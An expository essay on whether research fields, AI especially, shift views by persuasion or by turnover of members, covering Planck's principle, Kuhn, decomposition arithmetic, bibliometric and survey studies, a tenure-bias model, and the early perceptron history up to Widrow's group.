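# How AI research communities change their views: persuasion or turnover of people

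## What it means for a research field to change its view

A research field changes its view when most of its members stop working in one way and begin working in another. Artificial intelligence has done this more than once. In its first decades, many researchers built programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, an approach called symbolic AI. Most now work with neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. In between, some researchers changed their minds, others left, and a great many new people arrived. The result looks much the same whichever of these contributed most, but the difference matters for predicting how a field will respond to new evidence. A field whose members change their minds can shift as soon as the evidence is good enough, while one that changes only by replacing its members has to wait for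 new people to join and older ones to retire.

The best-known statement that fields change through turnover of people comes from the German physicist Max Planck, whose work on radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Planck wrote in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949) that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In the German, which Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints beside the English, the opponents die out gradually and the rising generation learns the truth from the outset. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traces the later quip that science advances funeral by funeral to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. Historians now call the claim Planck's principle, and several have tested it on real sciences, with mixed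 results.

Planck's remark came out of a dispute about heat. He held that the passage of heat from a hot body to a cold one is fundamentally different from the sinking of a weight, because nothing can completely reverse it. The rival school of energetics, backed by the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald and Ernst Mach, treated the two as perfectly analogous. Planck said his proofs were ignored. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann won the argument by deriving the one-way behaviour of heat from the motions of atoms, and Planck concluded bitterly that his contribution had been superfluous.

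This story is odd evidence for the maxim, because Planck does not count who died and who changed their minds, and he credits the outcome to someone else's argument. Planck also changed his own mind. He was at first somewhat hostile to atomic theory because he thought the growth of entropy (a measure of how far a process has run irreversibly) was a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a matter of probability. In 1900, in his forties, Planck needed a physical meaning for his new radiation formula and took up Boltzmann's line of thought. Two experimenters who believed they had found departures from that formula soon withdrew their objections after tracing the departures to a calculation error. Planck's pupil Max von Laue persuaded him on a further point about the entropy of light. The maxim seems more like the complaint of a man whose particular proof nobody wanted than a finding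 about scientists.

### What Kuhn added

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and made it famous among philosophers, but his own account is less bleak. It rests on the idea of a paradigm, meaning the shared methods, model problems and standards of success that most of a field works by at a given time. A research agenda is narrower. It is a programme of work built around one approach, and a field can hold several at once. The philosopher Lydia Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, stresses that a paradigm includes more than a theory. It also includes experimental techniques, ways of setting up a problem, and norms about what counts as a scientific response to one. A theory can therefore fail a test while the paradigm around it remains intact.

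Evidence alone may not settle a dispute between paradigms, because the two sides disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve. Many of Newton's critics thought that a theory of motion should explain what causes bodies to attract one another, but Newton's theory only described the attraction. Kuhn therefore did not consider lifelong resistance to a new paradigm a violation of scientific standards. Scientists who resist are confident that the old paradigm will eventually solve its remaining problems, and the same confidence sustains ordinary research between revolutions.

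Kuhn claimed, though, that most individual scientists can be won over in one way or another, a few at a time, until only some elderly hold-outs remain. The speed varies widely in his examples. Copernicus's astronomy made few converts for almost a century after his death, but few of Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to accept that his chemistry fitted the facts better than its rival. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, an effect that an opponent, Siméon Poisson, had derived from the theory to show that it was absurd. Kuhn therefore disagrees with Planck, who held that opponents never change their minds, but both think newcomers are easier to win over. Patton adds that for Kuhn the cause is position rather than age. People with little commitment to the old paradigm give it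 up more easily, and a fifty-year-old who has just moved in from another subject may have no commitment to it at all.

### Conversion without persuasion

Conversion happens when a researcher already in the field takes up the new approach, for whatever reason. Persuasion is conversion caused by evidence or argument. Turnover consists of entry, when people join the field, and exit, when they leave it through death, retirement or a move to other work. Planck's remark concerns the death of opponents and the arrival of a new generation, but in a young or fast-growing field, deaths are likely to be a small part of turnover.

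Researchers can convert to a new approach without being persuaded by it, because they have many other reasons to switch. A grant programme may favour certain methods, departments hire in the fashionable area, and reviewers ask why a paper omits the comparison that everyone else now includes. A researcher can respond to each of these pressures by changing what they work on, without changing their private opinion. Kuhn gives an example of reputation influencing the judges. Lord Rayleigh, already eminent, submitted a paper on some paradoxes of electrodynamics to the British Association, and his name was accidentally left off. The Association at first rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it with profuse apologies once his name was restored.

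Planck had met something similar as a young man. He entered an essay on the nature of energy for a prize at Göttingen and came second, though the judges awarded no first prize. They withheld their approval from his remarks on a law due to Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's professor of physics, who was then in a dispute with Hermann von Helmholtz in Berlin. Planck had sided with Helmholtz. He believed that this cost him first prize but also earned him goodwill in Berlin, where he took up a post in 1889. This is only Planck's reading of the judges' motives, and he did not change his position to please anyone, but a more pliable candidate would have learned to agree with the judges.

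These pressures can depend on evidence. A funding panel may favour the new approach because its members found the results convincing. Applicants who then adopt it to get funding are influenced by the panel's judgement of the evidence rather than their own.

People can also be persuaded of a new approach without fully taking it up. In a postscript to later editions of his book, Kuhn separated persuasion from conversion. By conversion he meant more than using the new approach; a convert thinks and works in the new paradigm as a native speaker does in a language. He wrote that some physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded but never felt at home in the new theory, even if they used it. Others could be persuaded and go on doing the old work because it was the work they knew how to do.

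Most studies of scientific change rely on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations. Publication records are good for tracking people, because with reliable author names an analyst can separate researchers who published in a field at both of two dates from those who published only at the earlier or the later one. Even this is rough, since a researcher who publishes nothing for five years looks like someone who left the field and then like someone who joined it. The records show research practice, meaning what people work on, but not necessarily what they believe. Using a neural network in a paper doesn't prove that a researcher thinks neural networks are the best approach to anything.

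Measuring researchers' stated beliefs requires a survey, but a single survey cannot show whether a group's members changed their minds or were replaced by people with different views. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh observed in *Where does social change come from* that discussions of public opinion tend to assume people have changed their opinions, when the people who make up the public may have changed instead. He showed how to separate the two effects with repeated surveys and applied the method to American attitudes about gender roles between 1972 and 1988. The two are harder to separate in research fields than in nations, because people can join or leave a field at any age and few surveys of researchers question the same individuals twice.

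### Dividing a change into its parts

The arithmetic is simple when there is data on who stayed. Let P0 be the share of a field using the new approach at an earlier date and P1 the share at a later one. Stayers, who are present at both dates, make up a fraction s of the later field, and entrants make up the remaining fraction e. Let pS0 and pS1 be the shares of stayers using the approach at the earlier and later dates, and pE the share of entrants using it at the later date.

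The later share is a weighted average, P1 = s·pS1 + e·pE. Since s and e add up to one, P0 equals s·P0 + e·P0. Subtracting that, then adding and subtracting s·pS0, gives:

P1 − P0 = s(pS1 − pS0) + e(pE − P0) + s(pS0 − P0)

The first term is conversion to the new approach, minus anyone who went back to the old one. The second is entry, which is large when there are many newcomers and they differ sharply from the field as it used to be. The third is selective exit, which is positive only when the people who left were less inclined to the new approach than those who stayed. If the leavers were representative of the old field, the stayers' earlier use equals the whole field's and the term is zero, however many people left. In its pure form, Planck's principle is the claim that the first term is close to zero.

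Suppose a field has 100 people, 10 of whom use the new approach. Forty people leave, 26 of those who stay adopt the approach, and 140 people enter.

| Group | People | Users at the earlier date | Users at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 40 | 2 | – |
| Stayers | 60 | 8 | 34 |
| Entrants | 140 | – | 106 |
| Whole field | 100, then 200 | 10 (10%) | 140 (70%) |

The share rose by 60 points. Stayers are 60 of the later 200 and entrants are the other 140, so s is 0.3 and e is 0.7. Conversion contributes 0.3 × (34/60 − 8/60), or 13 points. Entry contributes 0.7 × (106/140 − 0.10), or 46 points. Exit contributes 0.3 × (8/60 − 0.10), or 1 point.

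Fifty-two of the stayers originally held the old view, and half of them, 26, gave it up. Anyone who had worked in the field throughout would accurately remember many colleagues changing their minds. Persuasion can be common among individuals and still explain little of the field's total change, because as a field grows, its earlier members become a smaller share of it. If the field had stayed at 100 people, with the 40 leavers replaced by 40 people with the same leanings as the actual entrants, the same conversions would have contributed 26 percentage points to the change, and entry about the same.

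Economists have long faced the same problem in explaining an industry's productivity growth, which can come from existing firms improving, better firms opening or worse ones closing. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, criticise an earlier method that compares new firms with the industry's average at the start of the period, as the entry term above does with researchers. If all firms, old and new, improve at the same rate, the new ones make no difference to growth, yet that method attributes part of the growth to them. Melitz and Polanec instead compare entrants with survivors at the later date, and leavers with survivors at the earlier date. In Slovenian manufacturing, where labour productivity rose by about 50 points (in log percent) between 1995 and 2000, the earlier method attributes about 10 of those points to entrants,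 while theirs puts the entrants' contribution at about minus 2.

Their formula divides the invented field's 60-point shift into 43 from conversion, 13 from entry and 3 from exit, with rounding. This nearly reverses the earlier result, though both calculations are correct. The first weights each group by its share of the later field, so it describes where the new majority came from, and 106 of that majority's 140 members are newcomers. The second describes what happened among the people who were there throughout, whose use of the approach rose from 13% to 57%. The new approach would have won a majority without any entrants if the stayers would have converted anyway, but some of them may have converted because the newcomers were their students, co-authors or reviewers. So "persuasion explained little" describes the make-up of the later field, not what would have happened had nobody joined.

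Both formulas compare a field at two dates. They don't show how quickly the field changed, which depends on the yearly rates at which people join, leave and change their views.

### Whether the entrants were persuaded

One objection to the entry term is that the 106 newcomers who use the new approach may have weighed the evidence for both options and chosen it before they had any position to give up. If so, much of what the calculation counts as turnover is persuasion that happened outside the field, and it is a mistake to treat the two as opposites.

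A field that changes its view by recruiting new people may still be responding to evidence, through the people with the least reason to resist it. Kuhn quotes Charles Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists but trusted younger ones to view "both sides of the question with impartiality". In his postscript, Kuhn describes a similar process. When shown a few concrete results that the old school cannot explain, some scientists conclude that "whatever they are doing, it is clearly right" and set out to learn how, and this comes most easily to people just entering the profession.

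Planck's newcomers, by contrast, grow up with the new truth and never weigh it against alternatives. A student who learns an approach because it is on the syllabus, or because the jobs are there, has not been persuaded in any useful sense, and would presumably have learned a false doctrine just as readily. An approach may also attract people who already liked that sort of work and would otherwise have gone into another subject. All three kinds of newcomer count the same way in the entry term.

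The terms also affect one another. The 26 stayers who changed their minds may have trained many of the 106 newcomers, and a mentor's change of mind would then appear in the sum as a student's arrival. Finding out whether this happened requires evidence about what newcomers knew when they chose their approach, such as which courses they had taken, whether their supervisors still worked in the old way, and what else they had considered doing. Publication records contain little of this evidence, though they can sometimes identify a newcomer's first co-authors and what those co-authors had worked on before.

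## Do older scientists resist new theories? Tests in other sciences

If Planck's principle is right and scientists hardly ever give up an old view, those who have held it longest should be the last to accept a new one. Researchers have tested this by listing the scientists who were active when a theory appeared, finding out when each accepted it, and checking whether the older ones accepted it later. In the episodes studied this way, age mattered much less than Planck supposed.

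### Age and acceptance

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published a much-cited test of whether age affected scientists' acceptance of Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a journal of the medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, the year of *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Age had at most a minor influence on who accepted that species evolve. Written opinions are closer to stated belief than most historical data are, but they miss anyone who changed their mind and never wrote about it.

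Diamond then found in 1980 that age was only a weak factor in who accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. In 1988, Peter Messeri found stronger evidence against Planck in the case of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones. One plausible reason is that a professor with a secure post risks less than a junior colleague by backing a theory that might fail. If so, experience has two opposite effects, because older scientists have more invested in existing ideas but put their careers at less risk by supporting new ones.

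The speed of the change in geology is also evidence against Planck's claim. Geologists debated and rejected the idea of moving continents in the 1920s, and the next forty years of retirements did not reverse that. From the mid-1960s, magnetic measurements of the ocean floor and of rocks on land began to support the idea, and the physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists then gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years. In a field of constant size where careers last forty years, only about one member in eight retires in five years. Unless the field was growing very fast, most of the scientists who accepted the new view must therefore have held the old one.

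However, *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes evidence for continental drift that converted Keith Runcorn but few others. His group compared the path of the north pole recorded in European rocks with the path recorded in American ones. The two differed consistently, and the difference vanished if the continents had once been joined. Most geologists did not know the magnetic methods well enough to judge the result, and the specialists who did know them disagreed with one another, which gave everyone else a reason to wait.

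When geologists did convert en masse to plate tectonics, the theory was not yet proven. Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the conversion, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that a few major observations still seemed to contradict the theory. Geologists set these aside and adopted it because it accounted for so many of their measurements at once. This is the kind of persuasion Kuhn described, in which people weigh what a theory explains against what it doesn't and commit to it before the matter is settled.

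These tests are about who accepts new theories, not who comes up with them. Nintil's *age and science* lists the usual examples of youthful discovery: Newton at 23, Einstein at 26, Darwin at 29. Even if young scientists produced most new theories, older scientists could accept them just as readily. A weak effect of age on acceptance also doesn't show that a field changed mainly because its members changed their minds, since newcomers may still outnumber those who did.

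### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Resistance to new theories may also be easier to find in ordinary research than in complete changes of paradigm. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, point out that such changes are rare and that scientists have so much to lose by ignoring one that even reluctant scientists accept it. In ordinary research, no overwhelming result forces scientists to change their views, and a powerful individual may have more influence over which ideas are considered. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in the life sciences by measuring what happened to a research area when a leading scientist died.

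The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

The study then defined the research areas without using citations or friendships, since those might themselves change after a death. It took each paper from a star's final five years of life on which the star was last author (by convention, the head of the laboratory) and used a PubMed algorithm to find related articles from titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each resulting set of articles counted as one subfield, with about 76 earlier papers on average. The 452 stars gave 3,076 subfields.

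They then estimated what would have happened had the star lived. For each paper, they found others from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of similar age. This gave 31,142 comparison subfields around 5,809 living scientists. Publication in the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the deaths.

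Total output rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. These changes grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss.

The extra papers were unusually well cited. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers in the top 1% for citations, while their output of rarely cited papers did not rise. They wrote about the subfield's central topics but drew on more recent work, much of it from outside the subfield. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Few of these scientists were beginners, and they were not the star's old rivals. Their total output did not increase, so they were moving effort from other subjects.

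#### What had kept the outsiders away

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had blocked outsiders through grants and journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three were journal editors. The size of the star's reputation mattered more. After the deaths of stars cited more than the median, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13%. For less cited stars the rise was about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers think outsiders did not consider it worth challenging a dominant figure in that figure's own field.

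Barriers to outsiders could remain after a star died. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% after the death where few of the star's co-authors had served on grant panels, but did not rise where more had. Outsiders also entered less in subfields where researchers mostly cited and worked with one another. These comparisons are only suggestive, because several of the differences are not statistically significant and because the presence of well-placed co-authors, unlike a star's death, is not close to random with respect to a subfield's prospects.

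#### What the deaths do not show

The title and the result have made this the standard modern evidence for Planck, but the study concerns a different process. It neither compares competing theories nor measures what anyone believed. A former co-author who publishes less in a subfield may have lost a collaborator, funding or access to equipment, and need not have held a mistaken view. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the outsiders' new ideas mostly did not displace the old ones, using a citation measure of whether later papers abandon a paper's predecessors.

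The stars' ages at death also fit the maxim poorly. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of the oldest made little difference. The deterrent therefore seems to have been leaders at the height of their influence rather than elderly hold-outs. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping by such leaders can also help a new area build on shared methods, and they decline to draw policy conclusions.

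In terms of the earlier decomposition, the deaths led to exit among collaborators and entry among outsiders. The entrants were experienced people who had already formed their ideas elsewhere and needed an opening, so the change did not depend on a new generation growing up with the new ideas. The estimates apply to the life sciences, where research happens in many small, fairly independent areas. In a field that depends on very expensive equipment, Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take the leader's place.

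### Do individual scientists respond to evidence?

Psychology allows a more direct test of persuasion because researchers have repeated many well-known experiments and published the results whether or not they matched the originals. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, asked research psychologists how strong they thought certain effects were, both before and after four large replication projects reported on them. The same people answered both times, so turnover could not explain a change in the answers.

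The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had said they would. But they changed them less than McDiarmid and colleagues calculated that someone who trusted the results should under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Wishful thinking does not seem to explain the shortfall. Participants did not become more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their earlier belief, and having a personal stake in an effect did not detectably hold them back. UC Merced (2021), where one of the authors works, reports that people updated as much after surprising results as after expected ones.

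Another explanation is that scientists misread mixed evidence. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave researchers invented sets of four experiments testing one theory. Participants believed the theory more when more of the results were statistically significant, and they gave more weight to an exact repeat of the original experiment than to a new test of the same idea. But many underestimated the evidence for the theory when only some of the results were significant. The published abstract originally said, mistakenly, that they overestimated it, and van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Correction*.

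Suppose each of four experiments would detect a real effect half the time and would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of exactly two significant results is 37.5% if the theory is true and about 1.4% if it is false. That outcome is nearly 28 times likelier if the theory is true, so it is a mistake to read two successes and two failures as a draw.

So scientists can be persuaded, but they will respond to a steady stream of mixed results more slowly than they should. This is not a close test of Planck's claim, which was about people's commitment to a whole way of working. Revising an estimate on a questionnaire takes far less effort than retraining, and a psychologist who now doubts an effect may well go on studying it.

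### The cost of changing topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured part of that cost in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They used the journals that papers cited to judge how far each new paper lay from its author's previous work, and found that the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had. The penalty appears across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. It also appeared when events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people into new subjects, which makes it harder to explain the penalty by arguing that only researchers who were already struggling change topic.

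The penalty gives even a fully persuaded researcher a reason to continue their existing work, which can look to outsiders like the stubbornness Planck complained about.

The size and cause of the penalty are open to dispute. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee of an earlier version objected that the paper gave too little attention to the benefits of pivoting, and suggested that delayed rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result. *Become a better you* (2021) reports what looks like the opposite finding. Among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction most were the most likely to see their citations rise, and their rises were larger, with no difference in the number of papers. That study compares a scientist's overall performance before and after a change, and reports a correlation.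 Physicists may change direction because they have spotted something promising, and those whose attempts failed early may have gone back to their old subject.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even newcomers, who have no reputation to lose, face an admissions penalty when they apply for a PhD outside their own discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The advantage of having an insider's support may help explain why well-connected circles in the life sciences proved hard to enter.

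Cui and colleagues (2026) found that scientists rely more on older ideas as they age. This is compatible with the weak effect of age that tests found on acceptance of Darwin's and other theories, because a scientist can accept a new theory and keep using familiar methods and references.

### How a false paradigm can survive

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a field in which the better theory may not win. The idea came from experiments with flour beetles, described in *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017). Entomologists put two species in a jar of flour, and one always died out, but it was sometimes the fitter one. Beetles eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

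In the model, established scientists replace the adult beetles, and candidates for tenure (a permanent academic post) replace the eggs. There are two paradigms, Better and Worse, and nobody knows which is which. σ is the share of established scientists who hold the Better one.

1. Each established scientist trains students at a rate λ, and the students adopt their teacher's paradigm for life.
2. An established scientist, picked at random, decides whether each student gets tenure. Those who fail leave the field.
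3. With an unbiased judge, a Better candidate fails with probability α and a Worse candidate passes with probability β. Better research is better on average, so α + β is less than 1.
4. Judges favour their own side by a proportion ε. A Better judge multiplies both α and β by (1 − ε), and a Worse judge multiplies both by (1 + ε).
5. Established scientists of both kinds retire at the same rate.

What matters is the gap J between the two groups' chances of tenure. Averaging over the judges a candidate might meet gives

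J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

and the share of Better scientists changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

The Better paradigm gains ground when J is positive. Without bias, J equals 1 − α − β, which is always positive, so the Better paradigm eventually prevails however weak the tests are. Bias can make J negative when σ is small, because whether most candidates then face a hostile or friendly judge depends on which side they are on.

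Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of a science, the chance that an unbiased judge turns down a Worse candidate. If power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), the Better paradigm wins from any starting point. Below that level it wins only if its initial share exceeds a threshold:

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

Suppose that unbiased judges would pass 60% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones (α = 0.4, β = 0.5), and that ε is 0.2. The chances of tenure are then:

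| Candidate | Better judge | Worse judge | Average when 10% of judges are Better | Average when 30% are Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 68% | 52% | 53.6% | 56.8% |
| Worse | 40% | 60% | 58% | 54% |

The threshold here is about 22%, so a Better paradigm that starts with 10% of the field dies out, while one that starts with 30% takes over. In both cases, the two sides are equally biased and the Better scientists do better work. If improved tests cut the unbiased pass rate of Worse candidates from 50% to 40%, power would rise above the critical level and the Better paradigm would win from any starting point. Halving the bias would have the same effect.

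How far established scientists can hold back a new theory depends on whether decisive tests exist and whether anyone uses them. Before Galileo's telescope, astronomers had no observation that could clearly show whether the Earth moved. American breast surgeons, by contrast, had evidence and disregarded it. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic in which radical mastectomy, a highly disfiguring operation, saved no more lives than much milder ones. In 1968 it still made up 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer. Surgeons qualified by performing the standard operation well, whatever they thought of Crile's figures. A randomised trial confirmed those figures in 1981.

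The model's weakest assumption is that nobody changes sides after training. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute this assumption to Kuhn, but Kuhn thought that most scientists can be won over, and the geologists and psychologists above changed their views. The model assumes Planck's principle and works out its consequences, so it provides no evidence for the principle. Conversion among established scientists would make the trap easier to escape if they were responding to evidence, but would make it worse if they were conforming to the majority.

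The equation for σ does not include the retirement rate, because retirements shrink both sides proportionally. In this model, retirements help a new paradigm only if its opponents are older than its supporters, and even then it cannot succeed without students of its own.

Other models trace the weakness to publishing. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, found that when journals rarely print negative results, a field comes to accept many false claims as fact, though it seldom discards true ones. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that weak methods spread because laboratories that publish a lot place more of their students, who carry the methods with them. In their model, replication slows this spread but doesn't stop it. They also collected 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural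 sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found that the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over the period.

### Predictions for a young, fast-growing field

A young field loses few people to death or retirement. If it also has quick and trusted tests, the better approach should win from any starting point, but how it wins is uncertain. The model gives a rough limit on how fast an approach can spread from teacher to student. If each established scientist trains one student every two years, with no bias, and 60% of students on the new approach and 40% of those on the old one get permanent posts, the new approach takes about 44 years to go from 10% to 90% of the field. Even if the tests are so good that no student on the old approach gets a post, it takes about 15 years.

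Faster training shortens these times in proportion, but if a field switches in five years, something the model leaves out has almost certainly happened. Established members have converted, students have chosen a different approach from their teachers', or trained people have come in from other fields. Quick tests make all three more likely, since students and outsiders can see which approach works without asking senior researchers. Because it is hard to move far from one's earlier work, conversions should be most common among people who can apply the new approach to problems they already know. Counts of authors alone would understate these conversions, because newcomers would soon outnumber the converts.

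In a fast-growing field with weak tests, the views of the first few teachers may prevail, because growth speeds up movement in whichever direction the field is already going. Newcomers will then mostly share those views, so their agreement adds little evidence that the views are right. Waiting for a generation to retire would not help much. Better tests would help if hiring and funding depended on them, and so would entrants who trained elsewhere and don't depend on the founders.

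## Neural networks abandoned and revived, 1958–1990

AI researchers took up neural networks in the 1950s, mostly dropped them in the 1960s and returned to them in the 1980s. This happened within one working lifetime, so a few people took part in both reversals. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces this history through documents and interviews with many of those involved. It is detailed enough for readers to examine whether evidence convinced particular groups, whether they changed subject for other reasons, or whether they ran out of money.

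### What a perceptron could and could not learn

Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron in 1958. The US Office of Naval Research funded his work. His Mark 1 machine had a grid of 400 input points, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from up to 40 input points through fixed connections, and only the connections from the intermediate units to the output units could change. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights.

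Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights would sort the examples correctly, the rule would find such a set after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such weights exist. The smallest example is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Suppose one output unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. To compute XOR it has to meet four conditions:

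- For inputs (0, 0) it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For (1, 0) it must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- For (0, 1) it must fire, so w₂ > θ.
- For (1, 1) it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all four.

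Adding one unit between input and output, now called a hidden unit, removes the difficulty. In one such network, the hidden unit receives each input with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It then sends its signal to the output unit with weight −2. The output unit also receives each input directly with weight 1, and its threshold is 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
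|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Here a person chose the weights. In the 1960s nobody had a reliable rule by which a network could learn two layers of weights.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of these limits. XOR is the two-input case of parity, the task of determining whether the number of active points on the grid is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small, local observations into a judgement about the whole.

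They proved something similar about connectedness, the task of saying whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each intermediate unit sees only a small patch of a long figure, so that no unit sees both ends. If the figure is in two pieces, the total at the output unit must be below the threshold. A certain change at the left end would join the pieces, so the units that see that end must then add enough to push the total over the threshold. A different change at the right end would also join them, so the units there must also add enough to do this. If both changes are made, the figure is in two pieces again. But each group of units sees what it saw when only its own end changed, so the total rises by both amounts and the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure.

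Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program handles both tasks easily. For the first, it can count the points. For the second, it can trace the figure from one point and check whether any part is left over.

### What researchers already knew

Olazaran found that most of the decline in neural network research came before *Perceptrons*, and that the people building these machines knew their main limits well before the book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks, and noted that extra layers would cure it but that nobody had found a general way to train them. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems. He singled out as especially baffling the separation of a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness. Minsky himself told the common version of the story, in which the book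 killed the field. He said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those".

The two sides disagreed about what the perceptron's limits meant. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in 1970 that no perceptron enthusiast regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step. He also argued that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so failing at parity hardly counts against a model of human perception. The failure mattered a good deal to Minsky and Papert, who wanted machines that solved problems. Kuhn described this kind of disagreement between rival paradigms.

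Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it, but many readers took their book as a verdict on all neural networks. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had appropriated the work as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", though he also admitted that some hostility, and a wish to stop money going to misleading projects, had driven the research. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been arguing at conferences since the late 1950s, so most of Minsky's objections had circulated for years before the book appeared in 1969.

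Olazaran concludes that the controversy closed socially, meaning that one side lost the means to contest the other's reading of the evidence, although logic did not compel anyone to accept that reading. Symbolic AI had the backing of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and privileged access to scarce computers. Its programs also suited the rapidly improving digital computers, while networks of many units working at once did not. In *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran attributes the "official" interpretation of the debate to the growth of symbolic AI as an institution. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, wrote in 1976 that the main remaining evidence for their hypothesis was the absence of any specific rival. That absence was partly a result of how the earlier dispute had ended.

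This conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because Olazaran assumes much of it from the start. He follows a school of sociology in which technical superiority can never explain why a dispute ended, because superiority is only settled through the dispute. He would presumably have said the same of any controversy. His evidence does establish that the proofs in *Perceptrons* gave no good reason to abandon networks with several layers. But it also shows that researchers had a simple technical reason to leave, since three capable groups had tried and failed to train such networks.

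### How three groups stopped

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had built a machine called Madaline. In 1959 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised the LMS (least mean square) algorithm, a training rule that changes each weight in proportion to the error at the output. The rule worked for one layer, but Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in extending it to more. In the mid-1960s they began applying the same rule to antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, and this worked at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to clean up signals on telephone lines, and it later became standard in modems. When Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, Widrow thought its theorems irrelevant because his group's networks were already more complicated than the ones it analysed. He had changed subject because of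 his own results, and Minsky's arguments and a lack of funding seem to have had little to do with it.

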